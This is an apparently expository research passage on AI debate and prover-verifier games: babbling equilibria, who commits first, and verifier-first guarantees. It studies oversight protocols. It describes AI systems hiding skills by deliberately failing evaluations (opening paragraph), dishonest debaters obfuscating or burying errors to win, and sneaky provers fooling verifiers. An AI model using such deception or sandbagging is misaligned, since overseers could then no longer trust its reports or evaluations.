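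Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the same asymmetry to what AI systems can do. A system can hide a skill by deliberately failing an evaluation, but it can't fake a skill it lacks. In their model, the designer asks a system what it can do before deciding which actions to permit. Evidence that can't be faked helps only when the systems that have it want to show it. If more capable systems are also less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew each system's abilities and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, asking doesn't help, and the designer should give every system the same permissions.

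Debaters can also make arguments whose truth is easy to check but doesn't settle the question. In Heckett and Conitzer's running example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. One side has 32 historical examples in its favour and the other has 8. The politician has time to check only four from each side, and both can supply four, so checking them doesn't show which side has more.

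But the side with 32 examples can choose among 35,960 sets of four, while the other side can choose among only 70. The politician can therefore announce a random ranking of all possible sets and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The side with fewer examples then wins only about once in 500 debates. If each economist knows which examples the other has, a more elaborate rule picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time. Neither rule depends on whether one example is more relevant than another. Both work because the truth affects how much choice a debater has. However, Heckett and Conitzer assume that the politician commits to the rule in advance.

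Allowing debaters to show proofs doesn't remove every bad equilibrium when the judge is learning. If debaters never show proofs and the judge would ignore one, no player gains by changing strategy alone, so this is still a Nash equilibrium. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes it, but a learned judge may not respond sensibly to a proof, because it gets no training feedback on messages that nobody sends.

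### A judge that can look for itself

A critic's message can help the judge even if it proves nothing, because it can tell the judge where to look. Suppose half of all solutions to a problem are correct and the rest contain one wrong line out of 100. A judge that can check only one line, working alone, picks it at random and accepts the solution unless that line is wrong, so it is right 50.5% of the time. Now suppose a critic knows where any error is and is rewarded whenever the judge rejects. The critic can name any line, whether or not the solution is correct. If the judge checks the line it names, the critic's best strategy is to name the wrong line when there is one, and the judge is always right. This breaks the fourth condition, because the verdict depends on what the line contains as well as on what the critic says.

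Babbling remains an equilibrium here if the judge is learned. When the critic names lines at random, the judge does no better by checking those lines than by choosing its own, and the critic then has no reason to name the right line. Requiring the judge to respond sensibly to unexpected messages doesn't rule this out, because the critic already names every line some of the time, so no message is unexpected. A fixed judge that always checked the named line would rule it out.

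A judge with independent information may still learn nothing from a prover's messages. Suppose the judge has a private hunch about whether a claim is true, and a single prover wants it accepted either way. A message that makes the judge more favourable can only raise the chance of acceptance, whatever the hunch, so the prover would prefer that message for true and false claims alike. The hunch can improve the judge's guess, but the messages add nothing to it. The critic's words, by contrast, helped because they changed what the judge examined.

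### Debaters who know different things

Debaters with different information can reveal a truth that neither of them knows. Suppose the truth is a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Debater A sees another bit, chosen at random. Debater B sees the XOR of that bit and the truth, so B's bit matches A's when the truth is 0 and differs when the truth is 1. On its own, each bit looks like a coin flip, so neither debater learns anything about the truth. A judge that knows both bits can find the truth by checking whether they match.

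Now suppose A wants the verdict to be 1, B wants it to be 0, and the judge answers 1 if their reports differ and 0 if they match. If B reports honestly, its report is equally likely to match or differ from anything A says. A wins half the time whether or not it lies, so honesty is a best response. The same holds for B. If both are honest, the judge is always right, even though the debaters want opposite verdicts and their reports can't be checked.

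Wolitzky describes a related device, the jointly controlled lottery. Two players each name a number from 0 to 99, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. If either player chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other does, so neither can rig it.

This honest equilibrium exists only when the two possible truths are equally likely. Suppose the truth is 1 with probability 0.7. If both debaters report honestly, B wins 30% of the time. If B reverses its report, the judge is always wrong and B wins 70% of the time. Even at equal odds, each debater is indifferent between honesty and lying, so a small reward for some other feature of its report could make it prefer either one. Babbling also remains an equilibrium.

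This escape isn't available when two copies of a model argue about a question with the same materials. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposes a variation on the basic game in which debaters get separate, imperfect observations of the world. The paper describes this as especially relevant to questions about human preferences, where neither debater has all the relevant information.

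### Goals that depend on the truth

Economists have found several cases in which rival experts inform a decision-maker through cheap talk alone. These cases are consistent with the derivation because the experts' goals depend on the truth, whereas a debater rewarded only for winning has no stake in it. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider experts who each want a decision that deviates from the ideal one in a particular direction. For example, an expert who wants the government to spend a little too much on flood defences still wants it to spend more when the risk is higher. Krishna and Morgan show that consulting two such experts in turn never reveals everything, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

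Battaglini (2002) shows in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when a decision has several dimensions, experts can usually reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a city must choose where to build a hospital. One adviser wants it further east than the ideal site, and another wants it further north. The city can ask the first adviser how far north the ideal site is and the second how far east. Neither adviser has a reason to lie about the coordinate they are asked for.

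As Wolitzky presents the theorem, it requires that the advisers' biases not lie along the same line. Debate violates this requirement by design. If one adviser wanted the hospital further east and the other further west, both could be honest about how far north it should be, but the city would have no impartial adviser on how far east or west to build it.

Debaters may also dislike lying. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, combines cheap talk with a second kind of message that carries a penalty for falsification, and finds that the model approaches pure cheap talk as that penalty shrinks. A simple example shows how large the penalty may need to be. Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.3, so a judge that always rejects is right 70% of the time. A prover gains 1 if the judge accepts the claim and loses c for calling a false claim true. If c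 is above 1, the prover never benefits from lying, so the judge can believe everything the prover says.

If c is below 1, a judge that always believed the prover would give it a reason to lie about every false claim. In one equilibrium, the prover lies about three in seven false claims, and the judge accepts with probability c when the prover says "true". A "true" message is then correct half the time, and a "false" message is always correct. The prover says "true" in 60% of cases and "false" in 40%, so the judge's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4, or 70%. The prover's messages are now informative, but the verdicts are no more accurate than before. Babbling is also still an equilibrium, in which the prover always says "false", without penalty, and the judge rejects the claim whatever the prover says.

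### Should the judge simply say what it believes?

A judge trained for accuracy picks the answer it thinks more likely to be right. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the honest strategy and argues that it trains debaters poorly even if they could in principle give the judge what it needs.

In Demski's example, the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the human judge can add only two numbers at a time. As in the debate about prime numbers, the debaters should keep splitting the disputed part in half until they disagree about a sum the judge can check.

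Early in training, neither debater plays this way reliably. The judge has no reason to believe a debater's claim about half of the list, or the opponent's claim that it is wrong. Even if the judge catches one side in a lie, it learns little about which total is right when both sides make many mistakes. An honest judge therefore has little reason to reward a debater for breaking the sum into parts, so the debaters have little reason to learn to do it.

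Late in training, the judge becomes too trusting. In the version Demski considers, one debater answers first and the other must defend a different answer. A good first debater takes the right answer, so the judge learns that first debaters are usually right and that objections to them are usually lies. Even if the second debater exposes a false statement, the judge may reasonably treat it as a slip that doesn't affect the total. The first debater can then be much more dishonest without losing. If the judge instead distrusts everyone, it has only one small sum that it has checked and a set of unverified sums, which isn't enough to establish the total.

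Demski also considers a rule under which whichever debater is caught in a falsehood first loses, and the judge otherwise follows its beliefs. Suppose the first debater says the total is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says it is 91, with 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second. The first simply calls this a lie. The judge can't add up either half and knows that first debaters tend to be right, so it chooses 92. Breaking the sum into parts only gives the second debater more statements to defend.

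Paul Christiano, one of the originators of AI debate, replied that the judge should draw conclusions from what the debaters leave unchallenged. If no time remains, the judge gives its best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. Each extra round therefore lets the judge rely on larger claims. When the debate is about the sum of a list of numbers, for example, the judge can check the sum of two numbers itself. It can then trust an unchallenged sum of four, because an opponent who knew it was wrong could have narrowed the debate to a pair, and so on up to the whole list.

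This changes the result of the debate about 92 and 91. The second debater has justified its total and the first has not, so the second wins unless the first challenges one of the second's sums. If the first says the 50 is wrong, the debate moves to that half of the list, and whoever wins there wins overall.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, sets out rules of this kind, developed after experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters had often dodged questions or changed the subject. Under the new rules, each side makes an argument of two to four claims and then objects to the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round. If the debaters leave no objection in dispute before the rounds run out, the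 judge should assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that there are no other obvious ones.

Christiano acknowledged that the assumption about unchallenged claims is false early in training. Even at the end of training, a judge can conclude only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging the claim. Christiano thought the open research question was how much a judge should infer from that. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater can exploit the assumption by building an argument so large that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't say where. The error then goes unchallenged, and the judge accepts the argument.

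Organisers can address part of Demski's concern more simply by assigning each debater an answer at random, so that the judge can't learn to trust whoever speaks first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. Random assignment doesn't settle whether a debater can expose a false answer in the time available.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol that addresses this for some questions. If a claim is wrong, the protocol lets the opponent efficiently find a flawed part for the human judge to examine. Following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a debater whatever the other does. That guarantee depends on the judge ruling on the part it is shown, which a judge trained only for accuracy may not learn to do. If the first debater is honest in every training debate, a judge that always trusts it is as accurate as one that checks the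 disputed part, but only the checking judge gives the debater a reason to stay honest.

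## How does the order of commitment decide which equilibria exist?

A babbling equilibrium lasts because each player treats the other's behaviour as fixed. A player that commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will adapt to it, can take that response into account. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses how this changes the prover–verifier game. In its model, every equilibrium is complete and sound if the verifier commits first, before it learns which question it will face. If the prover commits first, its best strategy may be to reveal nothing. If they commit at the same time, both good and bad equilibria exist.

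### The abstract decision problem

Each question x has a correct answer f(x), which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover sees the question and sends one message. The verifier sees the question and the message and gives a probability q that the answer is "yes". The prover argues for "yes" whatever the correct answer is.

The prover's strategy is a rule p that assigns a message to every question. The verifier has a set of basic rules, each of which turns a question and a message into "yes" or "no", and it can mix them. If it puts 80% of the weight on rules that answer "yes" in a given case, q is 0.8 in that case. The prover can always send the same message for every question, and the verifier can always give the same answer. Anil and colleagues call this an abstract decision problem because it leaves open what the questions are and what limits the verifier. For example, the basic rules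 might be all the checks that a circuit of a certain size can carry out.

Both players try to minimise a log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to the answer the player wants. Let q be the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". The verifier wants the correct answer, so its loss is −log q when that answer is "yes" and −log(1 − q) when it is "no". The prover always wants "yes", so its loss is −log q in both cases. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. The game is cooperative when the correct answer is "yes", because both players then have the same loss, and adversarial when it is "no".

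The model assumes that one of the verifier's basic rules, v\*, is complete and sound:

- Completeness: there is a prover strategy p for which v\*(x, p(x)) = f(x) on every question x.
- Soundness: if v\* answers "yes" to question x after any message the prover could send, then f(x) = 1.

Suppose each question is whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, and the prover's message is a filled-in grid. The rule "answer 'yes' only if the grid is a valid solution to this puzzle" is complete, because every solvable puzzle has such a grid, and sound, because an unsolvable puzzle has none. Checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, so a verifier may be able to apply this rule even if it can't solve the puzzle. The verdict depends on the puzzle as well as the message, so the earlier argument that unchecked debate can't improve verdicts doesn't apply. We assume a good rule is available, so the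 remaining question is whether the players will end up using it.

### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, plays a best response. The leader anticipates this response, so it chooses the strategy a that minimises its loss at the pair (a, r(a)), where r(a) is the follower's best response to a. In a Nash equilibrium, each player instead minimises its loss while holding the other's strategy fixed.

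The leader commits to a whole strategy, such as "answer 'yes' only if the grid is valid", so leading does not depend on who speaks first. In every version of the game below, the prover sends its message before the verifier gives its verdict, even when the verifier leads.

Committing first can't leave a player worse off than choosing at the same time as the other player, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have played in the Nash equilibrium that is best for it.

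The condition about ties matters here. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) describes two standard conventions for a follower with several best responses. The follower picks the response the leader likes most under the optimistic convention, and the one the leader likes least under the pessimistic convention. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) use the pessimistic convention in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. Anil and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that equilibria are unique.

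### Eight possible orders

Anil and colleagues vary which player commits first, if either does, and when the players learn the problem instance (the question and its correct answer). This gives eight versions of the game.

| Order of events | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits, prover commits, players learn the instance | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier commits, players learn the instance, prover commits | Yes | Nothing |
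| Both commit at once, players learn the instance | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover commits, verifier commits, players learn the instance | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover commits, players learn the instance, verifier commits | No | Trivial verifier |
| Players learn the instance, both commit at once | No | Trivial verifier |
| Players learn the instance, verifier commits, prover commits | No | Trivial verifier |
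| Players learn the instance, prover commits, verifier commits | No | Trivial verifier |

In the last four versions, the verifier knows the correct answer before it chooses a rule. It can then choose the constant rule that gives this answer, ignore the prover and have no loss. For a solvable Sudoku, for example, it can commit to always answering "yes". This is an equilibrium, but the rule would also accept an unsolvable puzzle. Training a separate verifier on each labelled question would have a similar result, since each verifier would only have to memorise one answer. Training normally fits one set of weights to many questions, which avoids this problem.

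Anil and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers these four cases and includes the claim that a good protocol need not be an equilibrium in them. That claim seems to be a mistake. If the verifier uses v\* and the prover sends valid proofs, the verifier has no loss and therefore no reason to change its rule, and the prover can't gain by changing its strategy either. But there are also bad equilibria.

### A prover that commits to silence

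Anil and colleagues use a very small game, the simplified binary erasure channel, to show what happens when the prover leads. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" if it is 1. The verifier can't see the input. The prover can send message 0 only when the input is 0 and message 1 only when the input is 1, so neither can be faked. It can send message 2 whatever the input is. In information theory, an erasure channel either delivers a bit correctly or loses it, and message 2 stands for a lost bit.

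The prover has two strategies. Under full disclosure it sends the input itself, and under silence it always sends message 2. The verifier has three basic rules, which it can mix: answer "yes" only after message 1, always answer "yes", and always answer "no".

The table shows the average losses in bits for three of the verifier's options. The cautious option puts 99% of the weight on the first rule and 1% on "always yes", so the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 1 after message 1 and 0.01 otherwise. The last option ignores the messages.

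| Verifier's strategy | Full disclosure | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only after message 1 | Prover infinite, verifier 0 | Prover infinite, verifier infinite |
| The same, but cautious | Prover 3.32, verifier 0.007 | Prover 6.64, verifier 3.33 |
| Always 50% | Prover 1, verifier 1 | Prover 1, verifier 1 |

Suppose the prover commits first. If it chooses full disclosure, the verifier's best response is to answer "yes" only after message 1. The prover then has zero loss when the input is 1, but infinite loss when the input is 0, because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its average loss is therefore infinite. If the prover chooses silence, the verifier learns nothing and does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 50%. The prover's loss is then 1 bit whatever the input, so it chooses silence.

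This is the proof of Anil and colleagues' Theorem 1. If the prover discloses everything and the verifier believes only message 1, the pair of strategies is complete and sound, but it isn't an equilibrium when the prover leads. A silent prover and a verifier that always gives 50% form a useless equilibrium. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

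The outcome differs from that of the unraveling argument because the prover here chooses its strategy before it knows the input. In the unraveling argument, provers with good test results showed them, so silence became evidence of bad results. Similarly, a prover that already knows the input is 1 would like to send message 1, which cuts its loss from 1 bit to nothing if the verifier believes it. But a prover that must choose one strategy for both inputs has to consider what the verifier will conclude when message 1 doesn't arrive. It accepts a 1-bit loss on true claims to avoid an infinite loss on false ones. Economists use the term Bayesian persuasion for games in which one side commits in advance to what it will reveal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes Bayesian persuasion from cheap talk by this commitment.

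Theorem 1 rests on this one example, so it shows only that prover-first games can fail. The failure depends largely on the penalty for certain rejection, which is unlimited under log-loss. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover also leads, but this problem does not arise. Its opponent, the estimator, follows by assigning probabilities to the prover's claims. A fixed verification rule sets the payoffs, so there is no learned verifier for the prover to leave uninformed. The payoffs are also zero-sum, so there are no questions on which both sides gain by cooperating. The estimator has to follow because the proof constructs it through repeated play against a particular prover, which must be fixed first.

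### Good and bad equilibria in simultaneous play

If both players commit at the same time and then learn the instance, a good protocol is always a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 3). The proof works by checking each player in turn.

Suppose the verifier uses v\* and the prover sends a valid proof of every true claim. Then neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The verifier assigns probability 1 to the right answer on every question, so its loss is already zero. The prover has no loss on true claims, and on false claims no other message would do better, because v\* is sound and rejects every message.

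But a verifier that ignores the prover can also be in equilibrium. In the channel game, this happens when the prover stays silent and the verifier always gives 50%. If the prover switches to full disclosure, the verifier still gives 50% and the prover's loss stays at 1 bit. If the verifier switches to answering "yes" only after message 1, which the silent prover never sends, its loss rises from 1 bit to infinity. Both players would have to switch together to reach the good protocol, so Anil and colleagues call this failure a coordination problem. It is a babbling equilibrium in a game where the messages are proofs rather than cheap talk.

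This bad equilibrium is less robust than the one in a cheap-talk game. Suppose the verifier instead puts half the weight on "'yes' only after message 1" and half on "always yes". It then gives "yes" a probability of 50% after message 0 or 2 and 100% after message 1. Against a silent prover, its loss is still 1 bit, so this mix is an equally good response. But the prover can now cut its own loss from 1 bit to 0.5 by switching to full disclosure. As with the debaters who never show their proofs, silence is an equilibrium only if the verifier would disregard a genuine proof.

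### A verifier that commits first

When the verifier commits first, ignoring the prover is no longer a best strategy, because the prover will respond if the verifier starts using its proofs. By Theorem 2, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of this game exactly when the pair forms a complete and sound protocol, as long as the players learn the instance after the verifier has committed.

The proof is easiest to follow when the prover chooses its message after learning the question. We assume that every question has some chance of coming up.

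1. Suppose the verifier commits to v\*. On a true claim, the prover can find a message that v\* accepts, and it sends that message because doing so brings its loss to zero. On a false claim, v\* rejects whatever it sends. The verifier is right every time, so its loss is zero.
2. A log-loss can't be negative, so zero is the lowest loss possible. A verifier with any other loss could do better by committing to v\*. In equilibrium, its loss must therefore be zero.
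3. An average loss of zero means that the verifier is certain of the right answer on every question, given how the prover responds. It therefore accepts every true claim, which is completeness.
4. On a false claim, the prover sends whichever message gives it the best chance of acceptance. Since the verifier still gives "yes" a probability of zero, no other message could have won it over either, which is soundness.

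Conversely, if the verifier and prover follow a complete and sound protocol, they are in equilibrium, because the verifier has no loss and the prover can't do better on any question.

A verifier that can't answer every question unaided has some loss whenever it ignores the prover. The second step therefore rules out babbling and every other outcome in which the verifier makes mistakes. The equilibrium rule need not be v\*, since other rules may be just as good. In the channel game, the verifier's loss is 1 bit if it ignores the prover, and zero if it commits to believing only message 1 and the prover responds by disclosing.

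If the prover also commits before learning the question, it minimises its average loss over all questions. Against a sound verifier, a single false claim makes this average infinite whatever the prover does about the others, so it has no strict reason to send proofs of true claims. The first row of the table of losses shows an infinite loss for the prover under both disclosure and silence. Under the optimistic convention the prover discloses anyway, but under the pessimistic one it stays silent and the verifier does terribly.

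The optimistic convention has a different weakness. A verifier might accept a fake proof of one false claim but firmly reject every other false claim. The prover's average loss would be infinite whether or not it used the fake, so it could choose not to, leaving the verifier with no loss despite its unsound rule. Anil and colleagues appear to avoid both problems in their proof by analyzing each question separately, which amounts to assuming that the prover does its best on every one.

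A verifier can also give the prover the missing incentive to disclose by staying slightly uncertain. With the cautious strategy in the table, the prover's loss is 3.32 bits if it discloses and 6.64 if it doesn't, so it discloses. The verifier's loss is only 0.007 bits, and reducing the 1% further brings that loss as close to zero as the verifier likes, but never to zero. Under the pessimistic convention, the channel game therefore has approximate equilibria but no exact one.

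Later versions of the theorem don't need this repair because they use finite rewards. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a verifier that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and estimates whether it is correct. A single prover model is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The sneaky role replaces the false claims in Anil and colleagues' game. The theorem covers any verifier loss that is smallest only when the verifier is right and certain, and any finite prover reward that ranks solutions that match the assigned role above those that don't and then increases with the verifier's score. If the prover can choose a solution separately for each problem, maximizing its average reward means maximizing its reward on every problem that can come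 up.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* extends the result to a system that sometimes has the wrong answer. A separate translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and it earns its main reward by keeping the solver's answer, right or wrong. When the verifier leads, the equilibria are exactly those in which the translator keeps every answer, the verifier accepts every correct translation, and no incorrect solution can convince the verifier. Part of the proof is that if some incorrect solution could convince the verifier, the sneaky translator would gain by switching to it and so would not already be playing a best response.

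All of these theorems assume that a perfect verification rule exists. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that when no such rule exists, equilibria can fail to correspond to good protocols.

### Going first in training

In training, a player's strategy is its set of weights, and both players usually keep changing theirs. No one commits once and for all. Fiez and colleagues show how a learning process can still have a leader. Suppose the leader's loss is L(a, b), where a is its own strategy and b = r(a) is the follower's best response. An ordinary gradient step uses only ∂L/∂a, the effect of changing a while b stays the same. A leader's step instead follows

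∂L/∂a + (∂L/∂b) × r′(a).

The second term measures how a change in the leader's strategy affects the leader's loss through the follower's response. The leader also has to learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower stays close to its best response.

The second term can reverse the direction in which a player learns. In the channel game, suppose the verifier currently assigns 100% probability to a claim being true after message 1 and 50% after any other message. If the prover treats this rule as fixed, it does best to send message 1 whenever it can, because that reduces its loss on true claims from 1 bit to zero. A prover that leads also accounts for how the verifier will respond. The more often it sends message 1 for true claims, the lower the probability the verifier assigns after other messages. This raises the prover's loss on false claims, so it may prefer not to send message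 1 at all.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of updates determines who leads. In their example, if a company's email filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt until they find whatever gets past it, so the company leads. If the filter retrains every few hours but the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how the filter will react, so they lead, even though the company might think it moves first.

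The player that makes the decisions sometimes does better by following. In another of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a company fits a linear regression to people's data, and people can shift the data by up to a fixed amount to get a higher prediction. If that limit is 2 and the true coefficient is 1, manipulation adds 0.40 to the company's loss when the company leads but only 0.25 when the people lead. The people also do better when they lead, raising their predictions by 0.5 instead of 0.4. They then shift the data by only 1, because they know that the company would give the data less weight if they shifted it further. This doesn't apply to a verifier with access to a perfect rule, because leading already reduces its loss to zero.

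Updating more slowly than the other player isn't enough to make a player the leader. The slower player in Zrnic and colleagues' analysis tries a strategy, waits for the other to adapt and then measures how well it did, so its estimate includes the response. A slow player that takes ordinary gradient steps doesn't account for that response. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every update to the prover, which would make the prover the leader if relative speed were all that mattered. But the prover's gradient treated the verifier as fixed, so it had no incentive to withhold proofs to affect what the verifier would learn.

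They trained for a Nash equilibrium because the second term in the leader's gradient often takes a lot of computation. Their Corollary 1 partly justifies this: every equilibrium of the verifier-first game is a complete and sound protocol, and so is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. One can therefore find a Nash equilibrium first and then test whether it is also an equilibrium of the verifier-first game. They test this by freezing the verifier and either continuing to train the prover against it or searching directly for messages that fool it. A verifier from a verifier-first equilibrium should still accept no false claims.

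Hammond and Adam-Day describe a more direct way to make the verifier lead. The prover learns quickly in an inner loop, while the verifier learns slowly in an outer loop and includes the prover's response in its gradient. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which isn't feasible for a large model. Some approximations need less computation, but Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use these methods in their experiments.

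In each round of training, Kirchner and colleagues train a verifier on labelled solutions from earlier provers, then hold it fixed while they train a new prover against it. The prover is fully a follower, but the verifier is only partly a leader, because it learns from attacks that earlier provers found and its training doesn't account for the next prover's attack. They therefore describe their method as a search for an approximate local equilibrium, and they have no formal guarantee that neural networks will find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently.

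## How far does the verifier-first guarantee reach?

The guarantee for a verifier that commits first assumes that one of its rules never makes a mistake, whatever the prover sends. Hammond and Adam-Day state in Proposition 7 that when even the best available rule is sometimes wrong, a verifier-first equilibrium may not be a working protocol, and vice versa.

### Verifiers that make some mistakes

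The completeness error is the highest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim when the prover is helping. The soundness error is the highest chance that any prover can get a false claim accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if the two errors add up to less than 1, which means the verifier is more likely to accept any true claim than any false one.

Validity only just excludes babbling. If a verifier ignores the prover and can't tell some true claim from some false one, it accepts both with the same probability q. Its error is then at least 1 − q on true claims and at least q on false ones, so the two errors sum to at least 1.

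A verifier can check much more if it tolerates some error. In a classic example, a prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points in one produces the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same. A false claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten rounds.

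This test needs a verifier that can ask random questions, but the verifier in Anil and colleagues' model sends no messages. Protocols with no soundness error cover only NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Allowing several rounds, randomness and a small soundness error extends this to all of PSPACE.

### The counterexample

Hammond and Adam-Day prove Proposition 7 using four claims, numbered 0 to 3, where the odd-numbered claims are true. The prover has three strategies, and each strategy assigns a message to every claim.

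| Prover's strategy | Claim 0 (false) | Claim 1 (true) | Claim 2 (false) | Claim 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tempting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Literal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The messages shown here come from the paper's formula for the parity strategy. The paper's table lists different messages, but the argument works only with the formula.

The verifier can mix three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. It then always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8, and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8. If the prover uses the parity strategy, the verifier always accepts both true claims. No prover strategy gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time. The errors add up to 5/8, so the protocol is valid.

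The protocol isn't an equilibrium, though, because the prover is rewarded for acceptance even when the claim is false. By switching to the tempting strategy, the prover raises the chance of acceptance for claim 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 and loses nothing on other claims. A valid protocol therefore need not be a verifier-first equilibrium.

The other half of the proof contains a mistake. Hammond and Adam-Day say that the prover uses the literal strategy in the only verifier-first equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is invalid if claim 3 comes up at least a third of the time. Their calculation assumes that the verifier sometimes rejects message 1, but all three rules accept it. The prover would therefore rather send message 1 than message 3 for claim 3. The verifier does best by splitting its weight equally between "1 and 2" and "0 and 1". It then accepts every true claim and half of the false ones,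 which is valid.

A different example shows that the conclusion is still right. Suppose every proof has two parts and the verifier has time to check only one. A true claim's proof has no flaws, but a false claim's proof has a flaw in at least one part, and the prover chooses which. A verifier that checks a part at random accepts every true claim and half of the false ones, so a valid protocol exists. Now suppose the verifier can distinguish routine claims, half of which are true, from long shots, of which only one in 20 is true.

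A verifier that minimises its average log-loss should always check the routine claims. It should check long shots 10% of the time and otherwise reject them. It then accepts 10% of true long shots and 5% of false ones, which cuts its average loss on long shots from 0.95 bits to 0.24. This is a verifier-first equilibrium, but it is invalid because the verifier accepts a false routine claim 50% of the time and a true long shot only 10% of the time. The error rates, 0.9 on true long shots and 0.5 on false routine claims, add up to 1.4.

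This verifier still learns something from the proofs of long shots. A verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts would not read them, because rejecting every long shot is right 95% of the time, while checking one part of the proof is right only 52.5% of the time. Such a verifier moves first and commits to ignoring the prover.

### Scoring the hardest claims

Hammond and Adam-Day's repair lets the players exchange several messages and bases their losses on the hardest claims instead of the average. Let W₁ be the highest probability of a wrong verdict on any true claim, and W₀ the highest on any false claim. The losses are

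verifier: W₁ + W₀

prover: W₁ − W₀.

The verifier's objective is to make both terms low. The prover's objective also favors a low W₁, which rewards it for helping with the true claim that is hardest to prove. The minus sign before W₀ rewards it for fooling the verifier on whichever false claim is easiest to pass off as true. When the prover plays optimally, W₁ and W₀ are the completeness and soundness errors.

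In the two-part proof example, the verifier's loss is now 1.4 if it rejects most long shots without checking them and 0.5 if it always checks. It therefore always checks, even though this makes it less accurate on long shots.

These losses also fix a problem with log-loss in the binary erasure channel. Suppose the verifier answers "yes" only after message 1, and the prover must choose one strategy for both inputs. Under log-loss, the prover's loss is infinite whether it discloses the input or stays silent. Under these losses, it is 0 if the prover discloses and 1 if it stays silent, so the prover strictly prefers to disclose.

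The order of commitment still matters. If the prover commits to silence first, the verifier's loss is 1 whatever it answers. If the verifier then answers "yes" half the time, the prover's loss is 0, the same as under disclosure, so the prover has no reason to disclose.

Theorem 8 restores the equivalence between equilibria and valid protocols. If a problem has a valid protocol, then a prover and verifier form one exactly when they are in an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game.

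Nobody can test a verifier on every possible claim, so worst-case losses are hard to use in training. Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimising the average error on a labelled sample is enough under two conditions. The sample must include claims nearly as hard as the hardest ones, and the verifier with the lowest average error must also do nearly as well as possible on the worst claims in the sample. The long shots violate the second condition. Hammond and Adam-Day's alternative is to add an adversary that searches for the true claim and the false claim that the verifier is most likely to get wrong. This adversary has to know which claims are true.

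### When an equilibrium is only approximate

Theorem 8 depends heavily on what counts as "approximate". Hammond and Adam-Day choose the verifier's tolerance so that any loss below 1 is approximately optimal, and a protocol is also valid if its total error is below 1. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest total error that any valid protocol achieves. If a perfect protocol exists, the prover's loss can exceed its minimum by any amount less than 1.

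Suppose a verifier accepts only valid solutions to Sudoku puzzles. For each solvable puzzle, the prover sends a valid solution 1% of the time and a blank grid otherwise. The completeness error is 0.99 and the soundness error is zero, so the protocol is valid and counts as an approximate equilibrium, even though the prover almost always sends a blank grid. The theory of interactive proofs accepts this because repetition can widen any gap between the acceptance rates of true and false claims. Here, repeating the exchange 500 times and accepting after any success would raise the share of solvable puzzles accepted from 1% to more than 99%.

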